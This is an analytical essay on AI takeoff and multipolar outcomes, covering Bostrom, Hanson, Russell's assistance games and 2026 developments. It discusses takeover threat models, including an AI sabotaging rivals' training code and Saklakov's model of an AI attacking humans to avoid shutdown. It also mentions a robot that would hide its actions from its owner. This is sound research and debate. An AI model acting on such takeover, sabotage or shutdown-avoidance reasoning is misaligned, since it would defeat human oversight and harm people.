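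Bostrom expected an AI to show less restraint than people or states. They rarely gamble everything they have on doubling it, but an AI might value resources without limit and so take that gamble. Human conspirators also have to fear one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 seize power from the other 40, 35 of the 60 might later turn on the remaining 25, and everyone can foresee this. A unified AI doesn't have this problem. With a big enough technological lead, it might also be able to disarm its rivals with almost no loss to itself.

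Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In a later version of their model, each AI weighs the probability and value of every outcome before it acts. The leading AI nearly always attacks unless failure would harm it badly, for example through retaliation or lost trade. If neither AI knows which is ahead, each has more reason to defend itself, because its rival might strike before its own attack is ready.

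Bostrom's argument treats the AI as one agent with one plan. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a post for an online reading group on the book, pointed out that even an extremely capable AI might not be like this. All the running copies of a program could together outperform the rest of humanity and still have no decisive advantage, because thousands of different customers controlled them. Most technologies spread this way. Bostrom's conclusion that a highly capable AI could take control therefore requires either that the developer keep its best AI for itself or that the copies cooperate against their users.

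### If several AIs survive the takeoff

Bostrom gave one chapter to multipolar outcomes, which he argued could also go badly. If digital workers can be copied cheaply, competition might favour those that do nothing but work. Music, humour, romance and perhaps consciousness could disappear because they would no longer help anyone compete.

He also argued that a world with many AIs might later collapse into a singleton, and suggested three ways this could happen. One is a second breakthrough. Two projects might complete the first takeoff a few days apart, with neither able to defeat the other. But if research then runs thousands of times faster, those few days could be enough for the leader to develop a decisive new technology alone. Bostrom noted that this fails if espionage speeds up as much as research does.

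AI could also remove the limits on the size of organisations. Carl Shulman, whose work Bostrom draws on, imagined a state that staffs its police and army with copies of one loyal digital mind, and replaces each copy with a fresh one before its views can drift. Firms and countries that don't have to worry about disloyal staff could grow much larger than they can now.

The third is a treaty among the AIs or their owners, who would gain a lot from avoiding wars but would each have to check that the others weren't cheating. Even a perfect lie detector might not be enough, since a leader could order a secret weapons programme and then have the memory of it erased. A treaty that worked would count as a singleton even if thousands of AIs lived under it, so this part of Bostrom's claim doesn't imply that a single AI will end up in charge.

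Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that humanity should, on balance, prefer a multipolar outcome. Suppose each superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned. If only one survives, humanity has a 10% chance of an aligned one. If ten survive and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But their chances may well be correlated. If all ten developers use the same training method with the same flaw, the chance is still about 10%. And one aligned AI among ten may not be able to protect anybody if the others are at war.

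### The two agency problems

Bostrom's control problem is how the sponsor of a superintelligence project can make sure the result carries out the sponsor's goals. He divided it into two principal-agent problems. In the first, the sponsor hires developers who might be careless or disloyal. In the second, the project has to stop its own superintelligence from harming the project's interests.

The second problem already has the two-party form, with the project as the one principal and the AI as the one agent. The sponsor could be anyone from a single person to all of humanity, but here Bostrom treats whoever is in charge as a single party with a single set of interests.

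Bostrom concentrated on the second problem for a reason unrelated to takeoff. Employers have always had to deal with disloyal staff, and he thought that standard methods such as background checks and independent auditors would apply to the first problem. An AI that can plan strategically is different because it might behave well under testing and then act against the project once it is strong enough.

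The first problem now looks harder than Bostrom suggested. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence overthrows the existing government. One engineer who hid a backdoor in the system might be able to do this, a risk that ordinary employers don't face from a disloyal programmer.

Bostrom's discussion of the sponsor and developers also leaves out everyone else. He mentions that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed about 130,000 people at its peak and ultimately answered to American voters, who made up about a tenth of the world's adults. The remaining adults had no say in the project. In the reading group's discussion of this chapter, *Superintelligence 13*, a political scientist objected to the other members' frequent use of "we" and "us". He wrote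 that politics always includes a "them", and that even within one country rival security agencies keep secrets from each other.

The forecast of a single dominant AI limits the solutions Bostrom considers. A billionaire who sets up a foundation can rely partly on the law to keep it honest, since it can be fined or closed. Bostrom argues that society could not restrain an AI with a decisive strategic advantage in this way, because nobody could punish it. He also says that the project building the AI has to solve the control problem before the AI becomes superintelligent. That leaves methods that change a single AI internally or confine it.

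Bostrom had a separate objection to relying on society when there are many AIs. A balance of power might stop an AI with a pointless goal from taking over the world, but its owner would still have wasted the chance to build something useful. Someone who expected many AIs would still have a reason to study the second agency problem, though it would be less urgent and courts would provide a backup.

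The method Bostrom describes most precisely is value learning. Imagine writing down a set of values, sealing them in an envelope, and telling an AI to do whatever best realises them. The AI doesn't know what the envelope contains, so it has a reason to find out and to avoid irreversible mistakes in the meantime. It chooses the action y that maximises

Σ_w P(w | E, y) Σ_U U(w) P(V(U) | w)

Here w is a way the world might be, E is the AI's evidence, U is a possible set of values expressed as a score for each world, and V(U) means that U is the set in the envelope. The AI averages over its uncertainty about both the world and the values in the envelope. The formula doesn't require the AI to be the only powerful one, since any rivals are part of w. The envelope could contain one person's wishes or a fair compromise among eight billion people, but Bostrom's formula doesn't supply that compromise,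 so someone else would have to write it.

### Did Bostrom assume his conclusion?

The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, reviewed the book in *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014). He complained that Bostrom analyses the consequences of a sudden takeoff by one project in detail but gives little reason to expect such a takeoff.

This is a bit unfair, since Bostrom spends a chapter on why the takeoff would probably be fast or moderate and another on how large the leader's advantage would be. But in his own calculation, almost all of the explosion comes from the assumption that an AI keeps getting easier to improve. If recalcitrance stayed fixed at its crossover level and everything else in the example stayed the same, the first doubling would take about 10.5 months instead of 7.5, but the thousandfold increase would take about 13.5 years instead of 18 months.

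Bostrom supports that assumption with the past improvement of computers, which he treats as the result of roughly constant effort. But chip companies spent more and more on research over that period, so some of the improvement came from extra effort. Bostrom did say that his example was only an illustration and that nobody knew how recalcitrance would behave.

Hanson also doubted that one insight could make a huge difference. In a passage that Grace quotes, he says that in nine years of AI research he never saw one reasonable architecture do far better than another, and that getting many details right mattered more. His experience ended in the early 1990s, well before deep learning, which did depend on a few very productive ideas. But competitors learned most of those ideas from published papers, so the ideas didn't give any one project a lasting lead.

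Hanson was right about the most important part of the argument. Bostrom showed that a project could get far ahead if AI rapidly became easier to improve, and that this would be extremely dangerous, but he didn't show that it was likely.

### What a six-month lead is worth

A simple model separates the size of a lead from the speed of progress. Suppose a follower repeats the leader's growth after a delay L, and ability doubles every d. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

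2^(L/d)

| Doubling time d | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.4 | 2 |
| One month | 8 | 64 |
| One week | About 8,000 | About 67 million |

The delay is constant within each column. A six-month lead could mean a slightly better product or total superiority, depending on how fast the field is moving.

If growth is faster than exponential, the ratio of the leader's capability to its follower's increases over time. In Bostrom's example with falling recalcitrance, a leader with a six-month head start is about 1.3 times as capable as its follower when the leader reaches the crossover. By the time the leader has grown a thousandfold, it is about 260 times as capable.

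In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) used historical cases to argue that even a gradual, or soft, takeoff might produce a single winner. By a soft takeoff he meant something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, so a six-month lead would be worth 5 to 50 years of industrial progress. He later found an important flaw in one of his key arguments. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he recommended against including the post in a collection of the year's best work, though he offered an improved version.

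The model leaves out copying and theft. A rival that steals the leader's finished AI can cut L to almost nothing overnight. Bostrom thought that even a rival who could watch the leader closely might need many months to switch to a better approach. One member of Grace's reading group asked why a government with access to the leader's code couldn't run it. Daniel Filan replied that the government might take a while to accept that its own approach had lost, and that the code might not suit its computers. Those reasons explain some delay, but probably not many months.

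It also assumes that d stays constant. If each doubling takes longer than the last, the follower gets closer in ability even though it remains the same number of months behind. Training time may also limit how short d can be. On Millidge's figures for training a successor, a six-month lead allows only one or two rounds of improvement, and each would have to be enormous to produce a factor of 64.

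The argument doesn't explain how ability would turn into power, and this omission is the hardest to correct. Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's post, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. If ability translated directly into productivity, it would have to double about every two weeks for a six-month lead to be enough. One reader objected that an AI wouldn't need to outproduce everyone, because it could steal or concentrate on defeating a few armies. Christiano thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company was to get away with stealing from the rest of the world.

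His figure was more reassuring in 2014 than it is now, because the largest AI companies have grown since then. A company with 100 billion dollars would need to become only about 100 times as productive to reach the same total. To do that within a six-month lead, it would have to double its productivity about every four weeks.

Some of the omitted factors would help the leader. It might sabotage its rivals, which would make L longer, and it might use its early profits to buy more chips and hire more people. This economic feedback can turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. RAND, the American research organisation, has modelled this kind of feedback between two competing economies, tracking the gaps in how good their technology is, how widely they use it, and what hardware they have.

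### The conditions in 2026

In a January 2026 essay, Millidge considers what an AI that wanted to take over would need. Besides a short doubling time, it would need a large lead over its competitors and returns to self-improvement that don't shrink too quickly. It would then have to use its intelligence to gain control before its competitors caught up, perhaps by launching a cyberattack on their training runs.

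Millidge leans weakly against all this happening. In his early arguments, Yudkowsky imagined an AI thinking at close to the speed of a computer processor, but current models produce at most a few thousand tokens (short pieces of text) per second. Developers have to double their resources each time they want the same small reduction in a model's errors, and they wait months or years for new chips and power supplies. Millidge admits that progress could be much faster if AIs learn continuously as they work, or if most of the gains come from the software around a model, which programmers can change without retraining the model.

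The leading American developers seem to be close in capability. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how long some logic problems must take to solve. Anthropic then posted its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal model had found the core algorithm on 16 October. This is only one problem, but the comparison is useful because it involves the companies' strongest systems, including unreleased ones.

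The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, but the difference in hardware is much greater. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. The estimate compares single sites rather than national totals, but it suggests that a large advantage in hardware doesn't automatically produce a lead of several years.

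The evidence on self-improvement is harder to interpret, partly because Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of its progress. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. In an interview that The News International published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains.

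Both statements could be true. If AI research is getting harder, AI assistance might be keeping progress steady when it would otherwise slow down. That would be real self-improvement, but it wouldn't give anyone a runaway lead. The October report also contains measurements, whereas an executive in an interview has an obvious reason to make the company's technology sound impressive. I would expect a takeoff of Bostrom's kind to show up as a bend in the capability measure, and in October Google DeepMind hadn't seen one.

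*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in 2025, describes what such a bend might look like. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AIs to speed up progress on algorithms about fiftyfold. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, has stolen an earlier model and is only about two months behind. At that speed, a two-month lead equals about eight years of normal progress. In Millidge's summary, OpenBrain's AI either takes over the world or joins with DeepCent's AI to divide it. So even with such rapid self-improvement, the second AI may be strong enough to be worth bargaining with.

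### Could one project still break away?

The best argument that the first superintelligence could take control starts with the automation of AI research. Amadori and colleagues describe a widely held view that once AIs do most of this research, even a small lead will keep growing, because the better AI also makes faster progress. AIs might then also ease the shortage of computing power by designing better chips. There is some evidence for the first part of this argument. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 human experts at choosing experiments for eight AI research tasks. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, and the efficiency of such models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

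A developer with this advantage could keep its best model secret, so that rivals had nothing to copy and didn't know how far behind they were. It could start with sabotage instead of conquest. Its AI might break into rivals' computers and add small errors to their training code, which the rivals could mistake for bad luck. This could stretch a two-month lead to a year, giving the developer time to prepare something more decisive.

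Most of that is still conjecture. Even if choosing experiments well were all that mattered, a three-month doubling time would turn a six-month lead into only a fourfold advantage. The developers also have to run those experiments and train the resulting models. A competitor only slightly behind would have nearly equally capable AIs looking for intruders.

The strongest objection is that the leader has to beat everyone else combined. Millidge compares this to empire-building strategy games, where a player who gets ahead of computer opponents usually keeps growing until nobody can stop them. This happens much less often against human opponents, because the weaker players notice and form an alliance. Three rivals that joined forces would outmatch a developer twice as capable as each of them, and the developer's own government might take it over first. But an alliance of three wouldn't help much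 against a developer 64 times as capable as each rival.

The evidence from 2026 therefore suggests that several powerful AIs are more likely than a single dominant one, but it does not rule out Bostrom's scenario. A developer that secretly reached a doubling time of a few weeks and sustained it for half a year could prove that judgement wrong before anyone outside the company knew.

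## Assistance games with one human and one robot

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, shares Bostrom's worry that people could lose control of a superintelligent AI, and he wants the whole field of AI to change how it builds systems. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell wrote with three others, models one person and one AI as players in a mathematical game that researchers now usually call an assistance game. Both players receive the human's reward, but at first only the human knows what earns it.

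### From watching to teaching

The game grew out of inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and a program learns behaviour that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour, and the program infers what reward would explain it. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) traces his interest in the idea to the way flies and cockroaches walk. He could already see the behaviour and wanted to know what it was optimising.

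A household robot could use inverse reinforcement learning to work out what its owner likes, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might learn to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximize the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

The harder problem is that the method assumes the human acts as if nobody were watching. A person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher. A better teacher would show the robot where the spare coffee is and explain what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long, and the robot might ask about the button with the steam symbol. To explain this behavior, researchers need a model in which the human and the robot both act and each knows the other is there.

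The formal game has the following parts. In the example, which comes from the 2016 paper, a human makes a few office supplies and a robot then makes many more.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | Possible states of the world | How many paperclips and staples the human owns, and the round |
| A_H, A_R | Actions open to the human and the robot | The human makes 2 items; the robot makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each |
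| T | Probability of each next state, given the current one and both actions | New items simply add to the total |
| Θ | Possible values of θ, which only the human sees | Any number from 0 to 1 |
| R | The reward both players receive | θ for a paperclip, 1 − θ for a staple |
| P₀ | Starting probabilities for the state and θ | No items, and every θ equally likely |
| γ | How much a later reward counts compared with an earlier one | Later items count in full |

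Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions. Nobody has to instruct the human to teach or the robot to learn, because both raise their shared reward. Other AIs could enter the game only through the transition function T, as part of the environment, with fixed behavior and no goals of their own.

### Paperclips and staples

If the robot knew θ, its three options would be worth 90θ, 50 and 90(1 − θ). It should make only paperclips if θ is above 5/9 (where 90θ is more than 50), only staples if θ is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between. If it is unsure about θ, it can do the same calculation with the average of the values it still considers possible, weighted by their probabilities.

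Suppose that θ is 0.49 for Harriet, as Russell calls the human. On her own she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that saw two staples would conclude only that θ was below a half. It would take the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot learns that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

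In the best solution, Harriet makes two paperclips only if 92 paperclips are worth more to her than 51 of each item. That requires 92θ to exceed 51, so she switches to paperclips at θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. By symmetry, she switches to staples below 41/92. The robot then acts almost exactly as it would if it knew her preferences. Russell says the match is exact, but a fully informed robot would switch to paperclips at 5/9, or about 0.556. The difference lowers the value of the robot's output by at most about 0.11.

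Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a human who steers a robot around a grid to teach it which areas are valuable. An expert who cares only about immediate reward goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about anywhere else. A better teacher visits the other good areas too. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, the robot learned more from this teacher on all three of their measures.

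Uncertainty about the reward also gives the robot a reason to accept correction, a topic on Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda. In Russell's example, a robot can book Harriet a hotel whose value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. Booking it immediately is worth 10 on average. If the robot instead explains its plan and lets her switch it off, there is a 40% chance that she does, for a value of 0, and a 60% chance that she lets it continue, for an average value of 30. Waiting is therefore worth 18 on average. The robot loses this incentive if it becomes certain of her preferences, and it can become certain of something false if it ruled out the truth at the start. It also has less reason to defer to someone who often makes mistakes.

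### Why two players make the mathematics easier

When several players cooperate but each knows something the others don't, finding their best strategy is usually extremely hard. The general problem is NEXP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. General methods take time doubly exponential in the size of the problem.

An assistance game avoids most of this. A hypothetical coordinator sees everything that both players can see, but not θ. Before each move, the coordinator gives the robot an action and Harriet a rule, such as "make two paperclips if your θ is above 0.554". Since θ is the only secret and never changes, the coordinator only has to track the state of the world and the possible values of θ. With 1,000 states and 100 values of θ, there are 100,000 combinations.

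Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that any assistance game reduces to a problem with one decision-maker, known as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has one hidden state for each combination of a world state and a possible θ. They also showed that the best strategies depend only on the current state and the robot's beliefs about θ, so neither player has to remember how the robot came to hold those beliefs.

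If both players kept making private observations, the coordinator would have to consider everything each might have seen. With ten possible observations per turn, one player could have any of 10²⁰ histories after twenty turns. Having only one fixed secret avoids this exponential growth.

The theorem does not yet give a practical way to build such a robot. It requires a coordinator that can program both players, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible" when one is human. POMDPs are also hard to solve. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the reduced problem as still intractable for a robot that has to plan as it acts, and gives an exact solution for the special case in which the robot can resolve its uncertainty in one step.

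### A second human

Now suppose that the robot also serves Tom, whose θ is 0.2, and that it maximises the sum of their rewards.

| The robot makes | Harriet (θ = 0.9) | Tom (θ = 0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 paperclips | 81 | 18 | 99 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 90 staples | 9 | 72 | 81 |

If both report honestly, the robot makes 50 of each, which it values at 100, against 99 for 90 paperclips. But if Harriet claims a θ of 1.0, the robot values 90 paperclips at 108 and makes them. Her true reward rises from 50 to 81, and Tom's falls from 50 to 18. Any claim above about 0.91 would have had the same effect. Tom can restore the compromise by claiming a θ of 0, but then the robot has two false reports and little information about what either of them wants.

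When Harriet was the only human, she had no reason to mislead a robot that was maximising exactly what she wanted. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) call the setting with one human and one AI "appealing" because the two share a goal. With several humans, the game is no longer fully cooperative. The second hidden value of θ is a much smaller problem, because if Harriet and Tom both sincerely tried to maximise the total, the coordinator could still reduce the game to a POMDP by keeping track of both values.

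Fickinger and colleagues connect the problem to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. The theorem applies when a group uses a fixed rule, with no element of chance, to choose among three or more possible outcomes, and its members may have any preferences. Under any such rule, either one person decides everything or someone can sometimes gain by lying. A robot that learns from several people and then acts for all of them is using such a rule, with their behaviour as the votes.

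The paperclip example is an exception to the theorem. If we order the three options from most paperclips to fewest, each person's reward has a single peak, because nobody can rank 50 of each last. If the robot made 90 of one item only when both people named that option as their favourite, and 50 of each otherwise, Harriet would gain nothing by exaggerating. However, the total reward would sometimes be lower. If her θ really were 1.0, the robot would still make 50 of each, for a total reward of 100 instead of 108.

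In a second paper from the same year, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) mention this exception but set it aside, because preferences about real tasks are rarely so tidy. They also show that, for one common family of learning methods, a computer can quickly work out the most effective misleading demonstration, so lying isn't too complicated to be worthwhile. People can also mislead a system without computing the best way to do it. In 2016, pranksters took less than a day to get Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist comments, partly by feeding it extreme examples.

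They propose learning from work that matters to the people doing it. If Harriet has to live with what she makes during her demonstration, pretending to have different tastes leaves her with something she likes less. They prove that honesty is always best if people care enough about the direct results of their own work, compared with what the robot does afterwards. In a vote among three people on three options, lying helped voters with a third of the possible preferences when voting had no direct effect, but only a ninth when voters also received the reward for the option they voted for.

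However, this remedy gets weaker as the AI gets stronger. In the example, Harriet makes two items and the robot makes 90, so she would willingly spoil her two to influence the robot's 90. People would have the strongest reason to mislead an AI that did nearly all the world's work. Anyone who expects a single dominant AI therefore has a further reason to study games with a second human.

### A second robot

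The effect of adding a robot depends on whom it serves and what it can see. If two robots both serve Harriet and see everything that happens, there is no new private information, so the reduction still works, although the coordinator has more actions to choose from. If the robots work in different rooms and can't share what they see, each has a private history, and the problem is again the hard general case.

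If the robots have different owners, they no longer share a reward either. Suppose Harriet and Tom each have a robot with the same three options, and both people benefit from everything the robots make. Harriet's robot makes 90 paperclips, because they are worth 81 to her, while 50 paperclips and 50 staples would be worth only 50. Tom's makes 90 staples for a similar reason. The combined output is worth 90 to each person. If both robots had made 50 of each item, it would have been worth 100 to each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though each robot knows its owner's θ and serves that owner perfectly.

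### Russell on many humans and many machines

In *Human Compatible*, Russell spends a chapter on one human and one robot before considering many humans. He says we might hope to treat the pair as a model of the human race and its machines, each taken as a single unit. But he immediately adds that the human race isn't a single, rational entity.

He first considers a robot that is loyal only to its owner. When Harriet double-books an evening, her robot delays another person's plane. Making her legally liable wouldn't help much, because the robot would hide what it had done. Even if it never broke the law, it would jump queues and find loopholes, which would become intolerable if millions of robots did it.

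Russell considers a robot that gives everyone's preferences equal weight. Harriet comes home hungry after a long day, and the robot tells her that it is leaving for Somalia, where people need its help more. Nobody would buy such a robot, so Russell suggests that it might give its owner's preferences some extra weight, perhaps related to the price she paid, or that society might compensate her for the time the robot spends helping others.

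People also disagree about facts. Alice may expect rain and want to see a film, while Bob expects sun and wants to go to the beach. Both will accept a plan to see the film if it rains and go to the beach if it's sunny, because each expects to get their way. In general, a robot that makes such plans gives increasing weight to whoever's predictions prove more accurate. Russell calls this rather inegalitarian. He is also unsure how to compare one person's happiness with another's, though he is more optimistic about it than many economists.

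Russell says much less about many machines. He expects robots to coordinate so that they don't all leave for Somalia at once, and he describes self-driving cars that learn to drive courteously at junctions. Bostrom and others have proposed using friendly superintelligences to destroy hostile ones. Russell would use whatever tools are available, but he finds the thought of humans hiding in bunkers while superintelligences fight "hardly reassuring" and would rather stop the hostile ones from appearing.

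Hanson complained in his review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, that Russell seems to imagine a world where only Harriet has an advanced robot. If nearly everyone had one, the other robots would notice hers pushing into queues and would work together to discourage it. This is a good answer to cheating, but it helps less with the two robots that made 90 paperclips and 90 staples, since neither broke a rule.

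### Why the model has two players

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues justify studying the problem by citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on the problem's importance to humanity's long-term future and, in the same sentence, mentioning its short-term use in designing AI systems such as self-driving cars, personal assistants and robots that work with people. Their funders were similarly mixed, and included the US military's research agency DARPA, a Berkeley centre for research on self-driving, the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks, and Russell's centre, to which Open Philanthropy made a large grant that year.

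The two-player form has precedents that don't depend on the expectation of a single dominant AI. Inverse reinforcement learning usually had one demonstrator and one learner. In a 2014 model by Fern and colleagues, an assistant helped a person whose goal it couldn't observe, though the model treated the person as part of the environment rather than as a second player. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared their game to the relationship between an employer and an employee.

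The reviewers of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* don't seem to have found it strange to model one human and one robot. In the 2016 NIPS reviews, four reviewers asked for real data, clearer proofs and better examples, and none of them asked about a second human or a second robot. Perhaps they had more pressing complaints, but it looks as though machine learning researchers considered one human and one robot a normal place to start.

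The 2016 paper also describes a robot that serves a group with competing objectives as an interesting extension. Russell and Hadfield-Menell co-wrote both 2020 papers that studied this extension. A later article in BBC Science Focus, *How to make AI that works, for us*, lists satisfying many humans as one of two main difficulties the researchers were working on. They evidently didn't regard a single human as a permanent feature of the problem.

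There is some evidence that Russell pictured a single powerful AI. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he said that around 2013 he realised that giving a superhuman machine the wrong objective would set up a chess match between it and humanity, which humanity would lose. The comparison has one player on each side. But he described his solution as a "coupled system" and said the closest precedent was the economics of employers and employees. He seems to have taken up the problem because he feared that humans would lose control of AI, but he formulated it using ideas from economics and inverse reinforcement learning.

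*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* calls one human and one robot the simplest case and lists ways to extend it. It cites research on humans who are irrational, humans who don't know their own preferences, and multiple humans, but cites none for "multiple robots". Researchers might well have left this gap because they imagined a single dominant AI. They might also have left it because private histories and separate owners make several robots much harder to analyse. I don't think the evidence can distinguish between these explanations.

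### Assistance games in 2025 and 2026

For years, researchers could solve only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) scaled them up to more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Their assistant helps a player build a house in the block-building game Minecraft from a plan that only the player can see. The two share a score, gaining a point for each correct block and losing one for each wrong block.

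A standard reinforcement learning method learned to do almost nothing, because early in training most of its guesses were wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict the plan and the player's next actions, and used these predictions to search for good moves. With a simulated player, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. If a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often inferred the mistake and removed the other misplaced blocks.

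Laidlaw and colleagues want to train chatbots in the same way. Each message would be a move in the game, and the hidden parameter would be a description of what the user wants done. Developers now often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward an answer that merely looks good. In the proposed game, a second language model that knows the real task would judge the result, so the chatbot would get no reward for fooling the user. It would also have a reason to ask questions. Laidlaw and colleagues mention the control of superintelligence, but their main argument is about these everyday faults and would apply equally well however many AI companies there were.

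Theoretical work has also kept the two-player setup. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) considers a human and an assistant who play repeatedly and improve as they go. In the long run, its algorithms guarantee them at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward from the best joint strategy. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists believe is false.

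A very different model, from January 2026, also has one AI and one human side. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when an AI would seize power to avoid being shut down. The AI earns a reward of 1 per step, and each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before. If it cooperates, humans shut it down with probability p at each step. If it attacks, it pays a cost C and then runs forever. It gains by attacking if

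γ/(1 − γ) − C > 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

With γ at 0.99 and p at 1%, cooperation is worth about 50.25 and a takeover is worth 99 − C, where C is what the AI loses by attacking, so the AI attacks if C is below about 48.75. Saklakov also argues that if the AI would lose nothing by attacking, there can be no stable peace, because the humans would see this and try to shut it down first. He leaves the case of several AIs and several groups of humans to future work, but conjectures that one AI with a reason to seize power could destabilise all the others.

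Unlike an assistance game, this model assumes an AI powerful enough to dominate, because Saklakov stipulates that an attack always succeeds. The result depends heavily on that stipulation. If rival AIs could defeat half of all attacks, and a failed attack led to shutdown, attacking would be worth at most 49.5, even if the model deducted nothing for the attack itself. The same AI would then do better by cooperating.

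## Hanson's case for relying on law among many AIs

Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote about AI on the same blog in 2008. Hanson, who had worked in AI, expected many AIs of similar ability, so his work is an early test of whether that expectation leads to a different research agenda. Expecting many AIs led him to recommend less alignment research, because he thought law, competition and social norms could control them much as they now control companies.

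### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether rapid growth from AI would happen inside one project or across a whole economy. MIRI later published their posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. It plans to keep improving them in secret until it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan could work. The closest real case he knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better tools, including better tools for building tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that a few key insights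 are rarely enough, and that most tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of people who build and use them.

He then listed what determines how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap grows if earlier wins make later ones easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It shrinks if competitors copy one another, supply one another with parts or share technical standards. Hanson thought the gap had shrunk over history. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other, but farming and industry produced much less lopsided results, mainly because information leaked more easily by then.

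Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added a factor he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought this and the advantage from earlier wins explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. He also expected AI projects to share less than Engelbart, who was happy to share the mouse with fellow scientists. Projects with different values might not cooperate, and an AI that seized badly defended computers could then keep other AIs out. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would build on their wins any better than human teams with good tools.

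Engelbart's failure doesn't settle this, because people using his tools still had to do the inventing themselves. The close race among AI developers in 2026 fits Hanson's expectation better so far.

### Shared law instead of shared values

In October 2009 Hanson asked his law and economics students what sort of future robots they would want. Most wanted them weak, short-lived and easy to kill. He asked how they would treat him if he became a robot, and they said he should lose all his human privileges. Experts at a workshop around the same time were more willing to accept powerful robots, but mostly agreed that it was very important for robots to have the right values. Hanson thought it was more important for humans and robots to have a law they could both accept, and that both groups had missed this.

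Hanson compared the choice to emigrating. Someone who had to leave her country would want a new one where employers needed her skills and she didn't have to fear theft or violence. She probably wouldn't choose it by looking up its people's answers to a survey on values. Robots about as capable as humans would be like useful, law-abiding neighbours. Once robots were vastly more capable, humans would be more like retirees choosing where to live, with little work to offer and dependent on the locals to respect their savings. He thought this could go well for a long time if robots used the same law with humans as with each other.

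One reader asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips. In Hanson's view, this desire would be acceptable as long as the robots had to buy the metal.

Hanson develops the argument in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, his reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had warned that if a powerful AI valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence, we couldn't expect humans to survive in the long run. Hanson answered that Chalmers hadn't added to the three standard reasons people have to fear foreigners. The first is an ancient fear of strangers, which trade, contracts and treaties have made mostly obsolete. The second is that richer newcomers may outbid people for scarce things, but different values can help, since newcomers who prefer mountain views will leave more of the sea views to everyone else. The third is war and theft, which Hanson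 thought people prevent mainly by making commitments and monitoring one another, and this doesn't require them to be alike. He wanted humans and robots to live intermingled under the same institutions, so that many alliances would include both.

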